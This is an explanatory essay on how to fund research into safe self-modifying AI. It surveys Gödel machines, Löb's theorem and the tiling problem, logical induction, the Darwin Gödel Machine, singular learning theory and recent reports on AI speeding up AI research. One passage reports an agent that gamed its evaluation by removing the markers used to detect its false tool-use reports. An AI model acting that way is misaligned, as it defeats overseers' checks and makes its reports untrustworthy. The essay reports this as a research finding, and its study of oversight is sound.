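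The Human Genome Project started in 1990 with a working method for reading DNA. Frederick Sanger had published the method in 1977, and machines that automated much of it had been on sale for several years. Researchers also knew that the human genome was about three billion letters long. The main uncertainty was cost, so the project began by mapping the genome and paying for better technology. In 1998 a private company, Celera, began a competing effort with a faster way of putting the pieces together, which the leaders of the public project considered too unreliable. Both sides announced drafts in 2000.

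In each case, people knew where most of the answer would come from before the government committed itself. Koopman's formula also leads to concentration under those conditions. If the ministry put the probability at 96 per cent for microbiology and 2 per cent each for chemistry and physics, it would do best to spend all three of its units on microbiology. The three projects are therefore good evidence for concentrating money once the field is known, but they are little help in deciding what to do before then or in judging how often such projects fail.

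The American campaign against cancer is a closer match for the ministry's problem. In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon, and that December he signed the National Cancer Act. Nobody then knew what caused most cancers, but the National Cancer Institute was already spending heavily on a search for viruses that cause cancer in people. Most human cancers turned out to have other causes, though research on cancer viruses in chickens led biologists to discover that some of the body's own genes can make cells cancerous. Virologists supplied an important part of the answer, but turning it into treatments took decades of work by geneticists, biochemists and chemists as well.

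## Where the tools for studying self-modifying AI came from

As in cancer research in 1971, people researching self-modifying AI can describe what they need but don't know which field it will come from. A self-modifying AI changes its own code, its design or its weights (the numbers it learned in training), or builds its successor. Before it switches to a new version, someone needs reason to expect that version to pursue the same goals at least as well. If the new version is more capable, nobody can check all its future actions in advance. Deep Blue's programmers had confidence in it against Kasparov because they knew how it chose its moves. They could not predict the moves themselves, since anyone who could would have played as well as it did.

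Since 2003, researchers have studied self-modifying AI with ideas from logic, the theory of betting, evolutionary biology and geometry. For each idea, we can ask how old it was when they borrowed it and whether anyone had predicted that use.

### The Gödel machine

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel found a way to write arithmetic formulas that refer to themselves. He used them to prove that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used the same kind of self-reference to design a program that can rewrite all of its own code.

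The machine starts with two parts. One does its ordinary job, such as controlling a robot, and may do it badly. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, what is known about the surroundings, and the machine's own code. It generates possible rewrites of that code, each with an attempted proof. The machine switches to a rewrite only when it has proved that switching now gives a higher expected score than leaving the code alone. The rewrite may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

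When Schmidhuber's Gödel machine compares a rewrite with leaving its code alone, the value of leaving it alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Suppose the current code would earn 100 points without further changes, a rewrite would earn 110, and continuing to search would earn 125 on average. The machine can't prove that the rewrite is better than continuing to search, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite the machine makes globally optimal, given its axioms and resources.

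To search for proofs, Schmidhuber adapted a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. This helps because a short program can sometimes generate a very long proof, whereas the time needed to list every proof in order of length grows exponentially with their length.

The main drawback is that the machine has to ignore any change it can't prove is useful. A tool for searching through code would probably help a program that fixes software, but proving this would require axioms describing all the software the program might have to fix. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible self-rewriting program remained out of reach until powerful language models arrived.

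Gödel's technique was 72 years old when Schmidhuber used it, and Levin's was 30. Gödel was studying the foundations of mathematics before anyone had built an electronic computer, and it seems nobody in 1931 foresaw this use. The use of Levin's method was easier to predict, since in the 1980s Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, had proposed using it in AI.

### Löb's theorem

A second idea from logic revealed a problem with relying on proof. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that says it is provable can in fact be proved. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can, and he also proved a more general result.

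Let *T* be a set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic and, for any statement φ, let □φ mean "*T* has a proof of φ". Löb's theorem states that if *T* proves "□φ implies φ", then *T* also proves φ. In other words, *T* can prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can also prove the statement itself.

The argument uses Gödel's method to construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "□ψ implies φ". Suppose that *T* proves "□φ implies φ". Then:

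1. If *T* had a proof of ψ, it could also prove that this proof exists, and could combine the two to prove φ. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "□ψ implies □φ".
2. Together with the assumption, this gives "□ψ implies φ".
3. That is equivalent to ψ, so *T* has now proved ψ.
4. *T* can verify that proof, so it proves □ψ.
5. Steps 2 and 4 together give φ.

### Why a program can't approve its own equal

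Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent "tiles" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

Imagine a program that runs a chemical plant and takes an action only after proving in *T* that the action is safe. It has designed a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. To switch the successor on, it must first prove that doing so is safe:

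1. It can prove that the successor will open a valve, say, only after finding a proof in *T* that opening the valve is safe.
2. It can't work through all the successor's future actions, so it needs a general argument that any action with such a proof really is safe.
3. That argument requires "□φ implies φ" for every statement φ of the form "this action is safe".
4. Some of those statements are false, because some actions are dangerous. If *T* proved "□φ implies φ" for one of them, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that the dangerous action is safe.
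5. So if *T* is reliable, the general argument is not available, and the program can't approve a successor that follows exactly its own rule.

The program could still approve individual actions by proving each one safe itself, but then it would be doing the successor's work.

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms. A strong system can prove that a weaker one is reliable, so a program using system 3 can approve a successor using system 2, which can approve one using system 1. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and the last can't approve any successor at all.

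Another solution leaves the number of steps unspecified. Roughly, each program has to keep the plant safe for the next *κ* steps and trusts its successor for *κ* − 1. Since the code never gives *κ* a value, every generation can run the same code. The drawbacks are that the goal has to take a special form and that a program never trusts its successor quite as much as itself.

Yudkowsky's 2013 note on the "procrastination paradox" described another problem that can arise when a program fully trusts an endless line of successors equal to itself. Suppose a button has to be pressed once, on any day. Today's program proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. Every later program does the same for the same reason, and the button is never pressed.

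Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said they had only partly solved the problem and that their extension to uncertain environments was very crude. Some critics doubt that the obstacle matters much, because programmers routinely prove useful facts about programs even though no method works for every program. Others would keep one part of the system fixed, such as the proof checker, so that the system never has to approve a new one, although this would also prevent it from improving that part.

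Löb's theorem was 58 years old by then and had come from curiosity about an odd sentence. Nobody in the 1950s seems to have forecast its use in AI. But by 2003 Schmidhuber had made self-modification a question about proofs, so a funder who wanted to know the limits of his approach would naturally have asked logicians.

### Logical induction

Standard probability theory can't deal with uncertainty about mathematics, so it is not a ready substitute for proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from facts we are already certain of, so the laws of probability require us to be certain of it too. But for someone who hasn't calculated the digit, 10 per cent is a more sensible estimate.

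The team, also at MIRI, started from an argument about betting by Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937). In it, each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if a statement is true. A share in the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would have paid out in November 2026, once computers had checked Alpöge's proof. If a share in a statement costs 40 cents and a share in its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of getting $1, without knowing what the statement is about. Ramsey and de Finetti held that a rational person's prices should never allow such a guaranteed profit, which philosophers call a "Dutch book".

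This standard is too strict for mathematics, since anyone who has calculated a digit of π can profit by betting against someone who hasn't. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened it by considering only traders who can work out their trades in a feasible time, meaning one that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of days. A "logical inductor" is a set of daily prices from which no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

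They also found an algorithm that produces these prices. Each day it simulates more traders and looks for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing, while a separate process gradually proves theorems. Because the traders have to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change, a theorem from topology by L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that such prices exist.

Smooth trading also deals with some paradoxes of self-reference. One example is a statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 80 cents. Traders would buy it at 70 cents, because it would be true, and sell it at 90 cents, because it would be false. As the algorithm learns how such statements work, their prices get so close to 80 cents that no feasible trader can tell whether the prices are above or below it.

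In the long run, a logical inductor's probabilities match the values it expects them to have later. If it learns that it will later assign a statement a probability above 95 per cent, it already assigns the statement roughly that probability or more. A program that relies on proof alone can't trust itself in the same general way. The inductor's self-trust doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because high probability is not proof.

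But the guarantees hold only eventually, and nobody can compute how long that will take. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and nothing directs it towards a question someone needs answered. It forms beliefs but doesn't choose actions, so the chemical plant would still need a rule for deciding when to switch on the successor. LessWrong's list of posts on the problem runs to November 2024 and includes "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

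The betting argument was 85 years old when Garrabrant and colleagues adapted it in 2016, and philosophers had partly foreseen the adaptation. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 had called for a weaker version of the Dutch book test for people who can't work out every consequence of their beliefs. In 2012 three computer scientists used a betting market as a learning algorithm, and in 2013 Scott Aaronson argued that philosophers should take account of how long computations take. Someone who read Hacking in 1967 could have forecast much of the approach, but the result came 49 years later.

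### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up on proof and tested each rewrite instead. Their system is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. It can rewrite this code but not the model. It works as follows:

1. An archive starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files.
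2. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
3. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
4. The system tests this child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it is worse than its parent.

Under a simplified version of the rule for picking parents, an agent's chance of being picked is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50 per cent of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 10. One that solves 30 per cent and has no children gets a weight of 30, so the system is three times as likely to pick it. This gives weaker agents a chance to produce better descendants, and it seems to have helped. The line that led to the best agent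 on one test included two rewrites that had lowered the score.

Zhang and colleagues used two tests. SWE-bench consists of real faults in open-source software, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages. They ran the system separately on each for 80 rewrites, which took about two weeks for SWE-bench. They also tried the best agents on the other test and with other models:

| Agent and test | First agent | Best agent |
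|---|---|---|
| Evolved and tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Evolved and tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested there with a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The improvements were mostly practical, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best. When the team stopped the agents from modifying themselves and had the first agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed. The system also did worse without the archive.

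Choosing the best of many agents by a noisy score makes the winner look better than it is. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, the score rose 24 points, from 14 to 38 per cent. On the full test it rose only 16.5 points, almost a third less. The SWE-bench score of 50 per cent may also be somewhat too high, because the 200 tasks it was measured on included some used to choose the agent.

Tests also reveal only what they measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, problems could grow from one generation to the next. In a side experiment, they asked the system to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false reports. The team could see this in the saved code, but it might be harder to notice in a larger system.

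### Successors from 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, found that this is not always true. They borrowed the idea of a clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's 1957 term for an ancestor and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that their system guides its search by a measure of the whole clade. An agent that scores 40 per cent but has descendants that reach 55 is a better parent than one that scores 50 but has descendants that get stuck at 48.

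In the original system, agents also could not change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes a 2026 successor, Hyperagents, in which agents can also edit the procedure for modifying agents, and reports that this improved performance in several areas. This makes the system more flexible but gives up some of the safety of a fixed outer layer, and people have to judge changes to that procedure as well.

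The same paper traces this kind of open-ended search to artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce evolution's endless novelty inside computers. The idea of natural selection was 166 years old in 2025, and its use in AI was no surprise, since Alan Turing had proposed something similar in 1950. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and improving it through changes that would act as mutations, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He was roughly right about the method 75 years early, although he could not have known that language models would supply the mutations.

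### Singular learning theory

A self-modifying AI may also train a new neural network as its successor, whose code isn't in a form people can read. Tests might miss a change inside the network that matters later. Singular learning theory offers a way to detect such changes by studying the shape of the set of weight settings that work almost equally well.

Very roughly, a model is singular if different weights can produce the same behaviour, and *The Loss Kernel* (2025) notes that this is true of virtually all neural networks. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by *a* and then by *b*, when the right output is always zero. It is correct whenever *a* = 0 or *b* = 0, so on a graph of *a* against *b*, the correct settings form two crossing lines. Classical statistics assumes that there is a single best setting, like the lowest point of a bowl. That assumption fails here, most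 badly where the lines cross.

Algebraic geometers study shapes with singularities, such as crossings and sharp points. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that any such shape can be converted into one with only simple crossings. Around 1999 the mathematician Sumio Watanabe used this theorem to work out how singular models learn from data.

The central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of settings whose error is within ε of the best. As ε gets smaller, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε to the power λ, sometimes with a slowly changing extra factor. For *a* and *b* between −1 and 1, an ordinary bowl and the tiny network compare as follows:

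| Error | Area where error is below 0.01 | Area where error is below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*² + *b*² (bowl) | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| (*a* × *b*)² (network) | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 |

Both models have two weights, but many more settings of those weights work well in the network than in the other model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining neural networks, treats a lower learning coefficient, λ, as a sign that a network is effectively simpler. The local learning coefficient is the same quantity measured around one particular trained network.

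Watanabe's theory predicts which solutions learning will favour. After *n* examples, each solution has a "free energy" of about

*n* × error + λ × ln(*n*)

and Bayesian learning, which weighs every possible setting by how well it fits the data, favours the solution with the lowest total. If two solutions have the same error, the simpler one wins, as *Patterning* (2026) explains. If a simple solution has an error of 0.02 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has an error of 0.01 and a λ of 50, the simple one is favoured up to about 43,000 examples and the complex one after that. A network might therefore change its way of solving a problem quite suddenly during training, and its λ would change too.

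Researchers have found some evidence of this. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), they have used estimates of λ to identify the stages of learning in small language models and to distinguish the roles of the models' attention heads, the parts that move information between words. They have also applied λ and related measures to models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores other models' answers during their training.

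It is not yet clear how far the theory can be trusted for large networks. Most networks learn by repeated small corrections, not by Bayesian learning. Mathematicians have calculated λ exactly, or set limits on it, only for particular families of simple networks (*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, 2026). For large networks, researchers have to estimate it by sampling nearby weights. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), Lakkapragada tested the theory on small models and found that some results matched known laws while others deviated from the theory's predictions. These are all studies of ordinary training. A change in λ would show that a successor differs inside, but not whether the difference is dangerous.

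Hironaka's theorem was 35 years old when Watanabe applied it. There seems to be no record of anyone in 1964 expecting it to help explain machine learning. But Watanabe had neural networks in mind from the start, so a funder could have found the connection after 1999 by reading his papers.

### How much six cases can show

| Tool | Main idea borrowed | Source field | Age when borrowed | Earlier forecast of its use |
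|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (2003) | Self-reference (1931) | Logic | 72 years | None known |
| Löbian obstacle (2013) | Löb's theorem (1955) | Logic | 58 years | None known |
| Logical induction (2016) | Dutch book argument (1931) | Philosophy of probability | 85 years | Partial (1967 and 1990) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Natural selection (1859) | Biology, through artificial life | 166 years | Yes, in outline (1950) |
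| Huxley-Gödel Machine (2026) | Clades (1957) | Biology | 69 years | None known |
| Singular learning theory (1999) | Resolution of singularities (1964) | Algebraic geometry | 35 years | None known |

Three of the six ideas came from mathematics and logic, but this is weak evidence for funding mathematicians. Even if the six were a random sample of useful ideas imported from other fields, the true share from mathematics and logic could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. They are not a random sample, since each is well known enough to have attracted further work. They are also not independent, because Schmidhuber worked on two of them, MIRI produced two, and the Darwin Gödel Machine takes its basic design from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

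The ages of the ideas look more consistent, because every idea was at least 35 years old. This fits the evidence that some papers go unread in other fields for decades, but as with Hindsight and TRACES, the result depends on how far back one looks. Logical induction is based partly on an argument from 1931 and also resembles a learning algorithm from 2012, so its source could be considered either 85 or four years old.

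It is also too early to call these tools successes. None of them yet provides good grounds for trusting a much more capable successor, so the field that eventually provides those grounds may not be in the table.

The two forecasts in the table came from people who had described a problem in enough detail to say what kind of idea was missing. Hacking and Eells wanted a test of rationality for people with limited time to think, and Turing wanted a way to build a mind without designing every part. Funders may find it useful to look for problems described in this much detail. But researchers also ask for ideas that are never found, and nobody has counted how often.

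## Planning research on self-modifying AI

Anyone who pays for research on self-modifying AI has to decide how much to give the machine learning researchers who build such systems, and how much to logicians, biologists or geometers. The case for spreading the money consists of two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can't yet make self-modification safe, and will need results that nobody has.
2. Nobody can forecast well which fields those results will come from.
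3. Therefore a funder should support work outside the obvious field.

### How well the argument holds

Very capable systems fairly clearly need new results. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for a program that relies on proof to approve a successor that reasons as it does, and the tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine could miss anything they didn't measure. But the need for new results depends on how much people leave to the machine. If engineers read every change before it takes effect, ordinary review and testing may be enough. The required results may also not exist, which would be a reason to restrict self-modification but not to favour one field over another.

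Forecasts of which field a result will come from are mostly untested, so we can't conclude that they are usually bad. Some would have done well, as with penicillin and the Riemann hypothesis. The six ideas that researchers borrowed from other fields to study self-modification don't settle this, because a list of borrowed ideas doesn't show how often machine learning supplied its own.

Safe self-modification involves several problems, and it is easier to guess which field will solve some of them than others. A funder who wants to stop AI agents from cheating on their tests would start with the people who design the tests. It is much less clear which field will explain how a system could have good reason to trust a more capable one. Logicians and economists both study versions of that question. Economists have long asked how an employer can rely on an expert whose work the employer can't judge.

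Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if extra money for machine learning brings diminishing returns and outsiders can learn the problem in time. If so, the argument supports funding more than one field, but not splitting the money evenly among twenty departments. Suppose that a funder has three units of effort, as the health ministry did, and that all fields are equally quick to search. Under Koopman's formula, the funder should then spend everything on machine learning only if every other field has less than about a twentieth of machine learning's chance of holding the answer. Many fields might have a chance that small, but probably not all.

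### Whether machine learning already has the answer

Most current work on self-modifying AI consists of experiments with language models, which suggests that the needed results will come from language model research or a field close to it. A logician would have had little to add to the practical changes that improved the Darwin Gödel Machine. Experimenters also get results within weeks and can adjust their plans.

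But the field that runs the experiments may not supply the idea that explains them, as happened with nuclear fission and singular learning theory. The objection is a good reason to give machine learning the largest share and to be careful about how outsiders work. A biologist with an idea about how lineages stay stable can't test it on a large model without a partner who has access to one, so a grant to the biologist alone might achieve nothing.

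### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

Work in distant fields may also arrive too late. All six borrowed ideas were at least 35 years old when someone applied them. Much of that delay came before anyone had the problem in mind, so a deliberate search could be much faster, but it would still take time. How much time is left depends on how soon AI systems can improve themselves with little human help, and the evidence on that conflicts.

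Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was taking over some parts of the research while people remained involved. By September AI was writing 91.3 per cent of the lab's code changes, but only 11.9 per cent of changes went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

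These figures are compatible, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. Suppose that building a model takes 100 days and that 20 of those are spent writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the job still takes 82 days, and with instant coding it would take 80. Huxiu's article mentions parts that AI can't easily shorten, such as training runs that last months and data centres that take years to build.

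On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own. AI could have contributed a lot to the new models without making the whole process much faster. The lab also had reason to sound more confident in a newspaper interview than in a safety report. The four releases are a poor measure of research speed, since a company chooses when to release its models.

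Outside investigators found more acceleration at Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining company data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would be an increase of about 0.7 times the earlier rate.

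The estimate is less firm than that range suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Forecasts of how far and how soon AI will automate AI research differ widely. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop in July 2025, says some observers expect fully automated AI research, while others see AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd's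 extrapolation extends a short run of internal data a long way. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz points out that its team had not expected to find much acceleration. People who predicted when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved also underestimated the pace of progress. A funder can't rule out a deadline of two years or one of ten.

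### The best division for two deadlines

Koopman's formula can show how much the deadline matters. Suppose a funder gives machine learning a 60 per cent chance of holding the answer, neighbouring fields such as logic and theoretical computer science 25 per cent, and distant fields such as biology and economics 15 per cent. Suppose also that newcomers from neighbouring fields need six months to learn the problem, and those from distant fields need a year. These probabilities and learning times are invented. Newcomers from distant fields can then use 90 per cent of their time if the deadline is ten years, but only half if it is two. The funder has three units of effort in either case.

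| Deadline | Machine learning | Neighbouring fields | Distant fields | Chance of success | Chance with everything in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 59% | 30% | 11% | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Two years | 65% | 35% | None | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Most of the gain comes from including neighbouring fields. With the short deadline, distant fields get nothing, because the first pound spent there adds less than the last pound spent elsewhere. A funder with a fixed income of 0.3 units a year could spend only 0.6 units in two years, and should spend all of it on machine learning.

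If the budget is the same, planning for the wrong deadline makes little difference. A funder who uses the ten-year division but turns out to have two years loses less than one percentage point, as does a funder who makes the opposite mistake. Misjudging which fields the result might come from matters more. If the true chances were 40 per cent for machine learning, 25 for its neighbours and 35 for distant fields, the division that includes distant fields would do about six percentage points better over ten years than the one that leaves them out. Spending about a tenth of the budget on distant fields is therefore a worthwhile precaution against being wrong about the source, provided the funder has enough money to search the nearer fields properly as well. The money for distant fields has to be spent early, because newcomers who start in the eighth year are in much the same position as those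 with a two-year deadline.

### Breadth as an excuse for weak projects

A funder who values breadth for its own sake may fund bad proposals because they sound unusual. The high success rate of unusual papers doesn't justify this, because it leaves out projects that failed before publication. In Koopman's formula, a field's priority depends only on the chance that it holds the answer and how fast people can search it, not on its distance from machine learning.

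Funders can fix this by holding projects from distant fields to the same standard as those from near ones. Applicants can say which problem in self-modification they would solve and what result would make them give up. A specialist from the applicant's field can judge whether the method is sound but may not know whether it matters for AI, so the funder also needs a reviewer who knows the problem. The NIH grants suggest that reviewers can do little more than screen out weak applications, because their scores hardly separated the good ones from one another. Choosing at random among the remaining applications, as Clauset proposes, would at least prevent reviewers from favouring their own disciplines.

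### Two programmes that recruit from other fields

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project to fund research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The project had £15 million from public, private and charitable partners, and offered grants of up to £1 million, plus computing power for those who needed it. Besides machine learning researchers, it invited people from cryptography, information theory, computational complexity theory, game theory, economics, probability and cognitive science, and it published a list of open problems arranged largely by discipline.

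Complexity theory shows why such an invitation can make sense. Since the 1980s its researchers have studied "interactive proofs", in which a checker with little computing power questions a far more powerful prover and catches false claims with high probability. An AI that has to judge a more capable successor is in a similar position to the checker. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, now the institute's chief scientist, and two colleagues used the analogy with interactive proofs to propose that two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. The analogy is imperfect because the claim that a successor is safe may not have a definite answer, as a mathematical claim does.

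By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. These grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge them by results. In the terms of the example above, the project mostly covers machine learning and neighbouring fields and, to a lesser extent, reaches distant fields through economics and cognitive science.

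PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), now called Principles of Intelligence, has run a summer fellowship since 2022. The fellowship lasts about three months and pairs researchers from subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, economics and law with mentors who work on AI safety. The organisation's founders assumed that brains, markets and AI systems have enough in common for ideas about one to help with another.

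The best-known result from its circle came from a longer programme for affiliates. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, worked with the physicist Paul Riechers and others on computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed in the 1980s to work out what one must remember about the past to predict the future. They trained a small network, similar to a language model, on sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states. The theory implies that an ideal predictor's beliefs about the hidden state, plotted as points in a triangle, form a particular fractal. The team found that fractal in the network's internal activity and published the result in 2024. Shai and Riechers then founded Simplex, an organisation that continues the work.

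This example shows that a distant field can produce something useful for examining networks, which may one day help people compare a system with its successor. It is weak evidence of how often that happens, because PIBBSS has supported dozens of other people. A fairer test would follow applicants who narrowly got or narrowly missed a place and compare the two groups, much as economists compared research areas on either side of the NIH's cut-offs.

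### What each measure costs and assumes

| Measure | Rough cost | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Stating problems for outsiders | A few salaries for some months | Insiders know what is missing |
| Open calls | The grants, plus applicants' and reviewers' time | The right people notice, and reviewers can judge them |
| Prizes | The prize, if anyone wins | People can check an answer, and can afford to work unpaid |
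| Scouts in distant fields | Perhaps £20,000 each | A few months are enough to recognise a useful idea |
| AI searches of the literature | Computing, plus experts to check the results | Someone has already published the idea |
| Dates for moving money | Almost nothing | The funder will have learned something by then |

Planning starts with a precise statement of the problem, because calls for proposals, prizes and searches all work badly without one. Hilbert and Ackermann's question about mechanical proof was precise enough that Church and Turing could answer it without knowing why anyone had asked it. The Löbian obstacle is almost as easy to give to someone outside the field. "Make sure the successor has good values" is too vague for that and will attract vague proposals.

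In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, offered prizes for work on a problem of intermediate clarity, which was how to make an AI report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for the better ones, but nobody solved the problem. The center couldn't expect a complete solution, so it had to pay for promising ideas and lost the main advantage of a prize, which is that the funder pays nothing for failed attempts.

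Scouts are best suited to the fields a funder knows least about. A scout might be an immunologist who spends three months learning about self-modifying AI and then reports whether anything in immunology is relevant to it. Fifty scouts would cost as much as one of the Alignment Project's largest grants. Most would presumably find nothing, which is still useful if it lets the funder rule out a field. A scout who hopes for a larger grant has an incentive to find a connection, so the funder should pay the same for a negative report and have someone else judge the positive ones.

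An AI search could cover all those fields in days, and AI has already combined distant parts of mathematics. But such a search shifts the work to whoever checks the results. The more than 600 scientists surveyed in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but they also described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI's output. A funder might therefore start with the logical side of self-modification, where Lean can check a proposed theorem. Before asking for analogies from biology, the funder should set aside money for experiments.

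Setting dates in advance helps only if the funder expects to learn more by then than that the result hasn't been found. Here, the funder is most likely to learn something about the deadline. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose ways to track how far AI has automated AI research and whether this speeds up progress in capabilities more than in safety. A funder could decide now to start no more projects in distant fields, and to spend the money on finishing the promising ones, if the share of Google DeepMind's code changes that need almost no human instruction rises from 12 per cent to 50 per cent.

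Such a rule has to be precise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If specialists with access to private data can't be sure whether a threshold has been crossed, a funder outside the company has little chance of knowing. The funder would do better to base the rule on a figure that someone else publishes regularly, and to move the money on a fixed date if the figure stops appearing.
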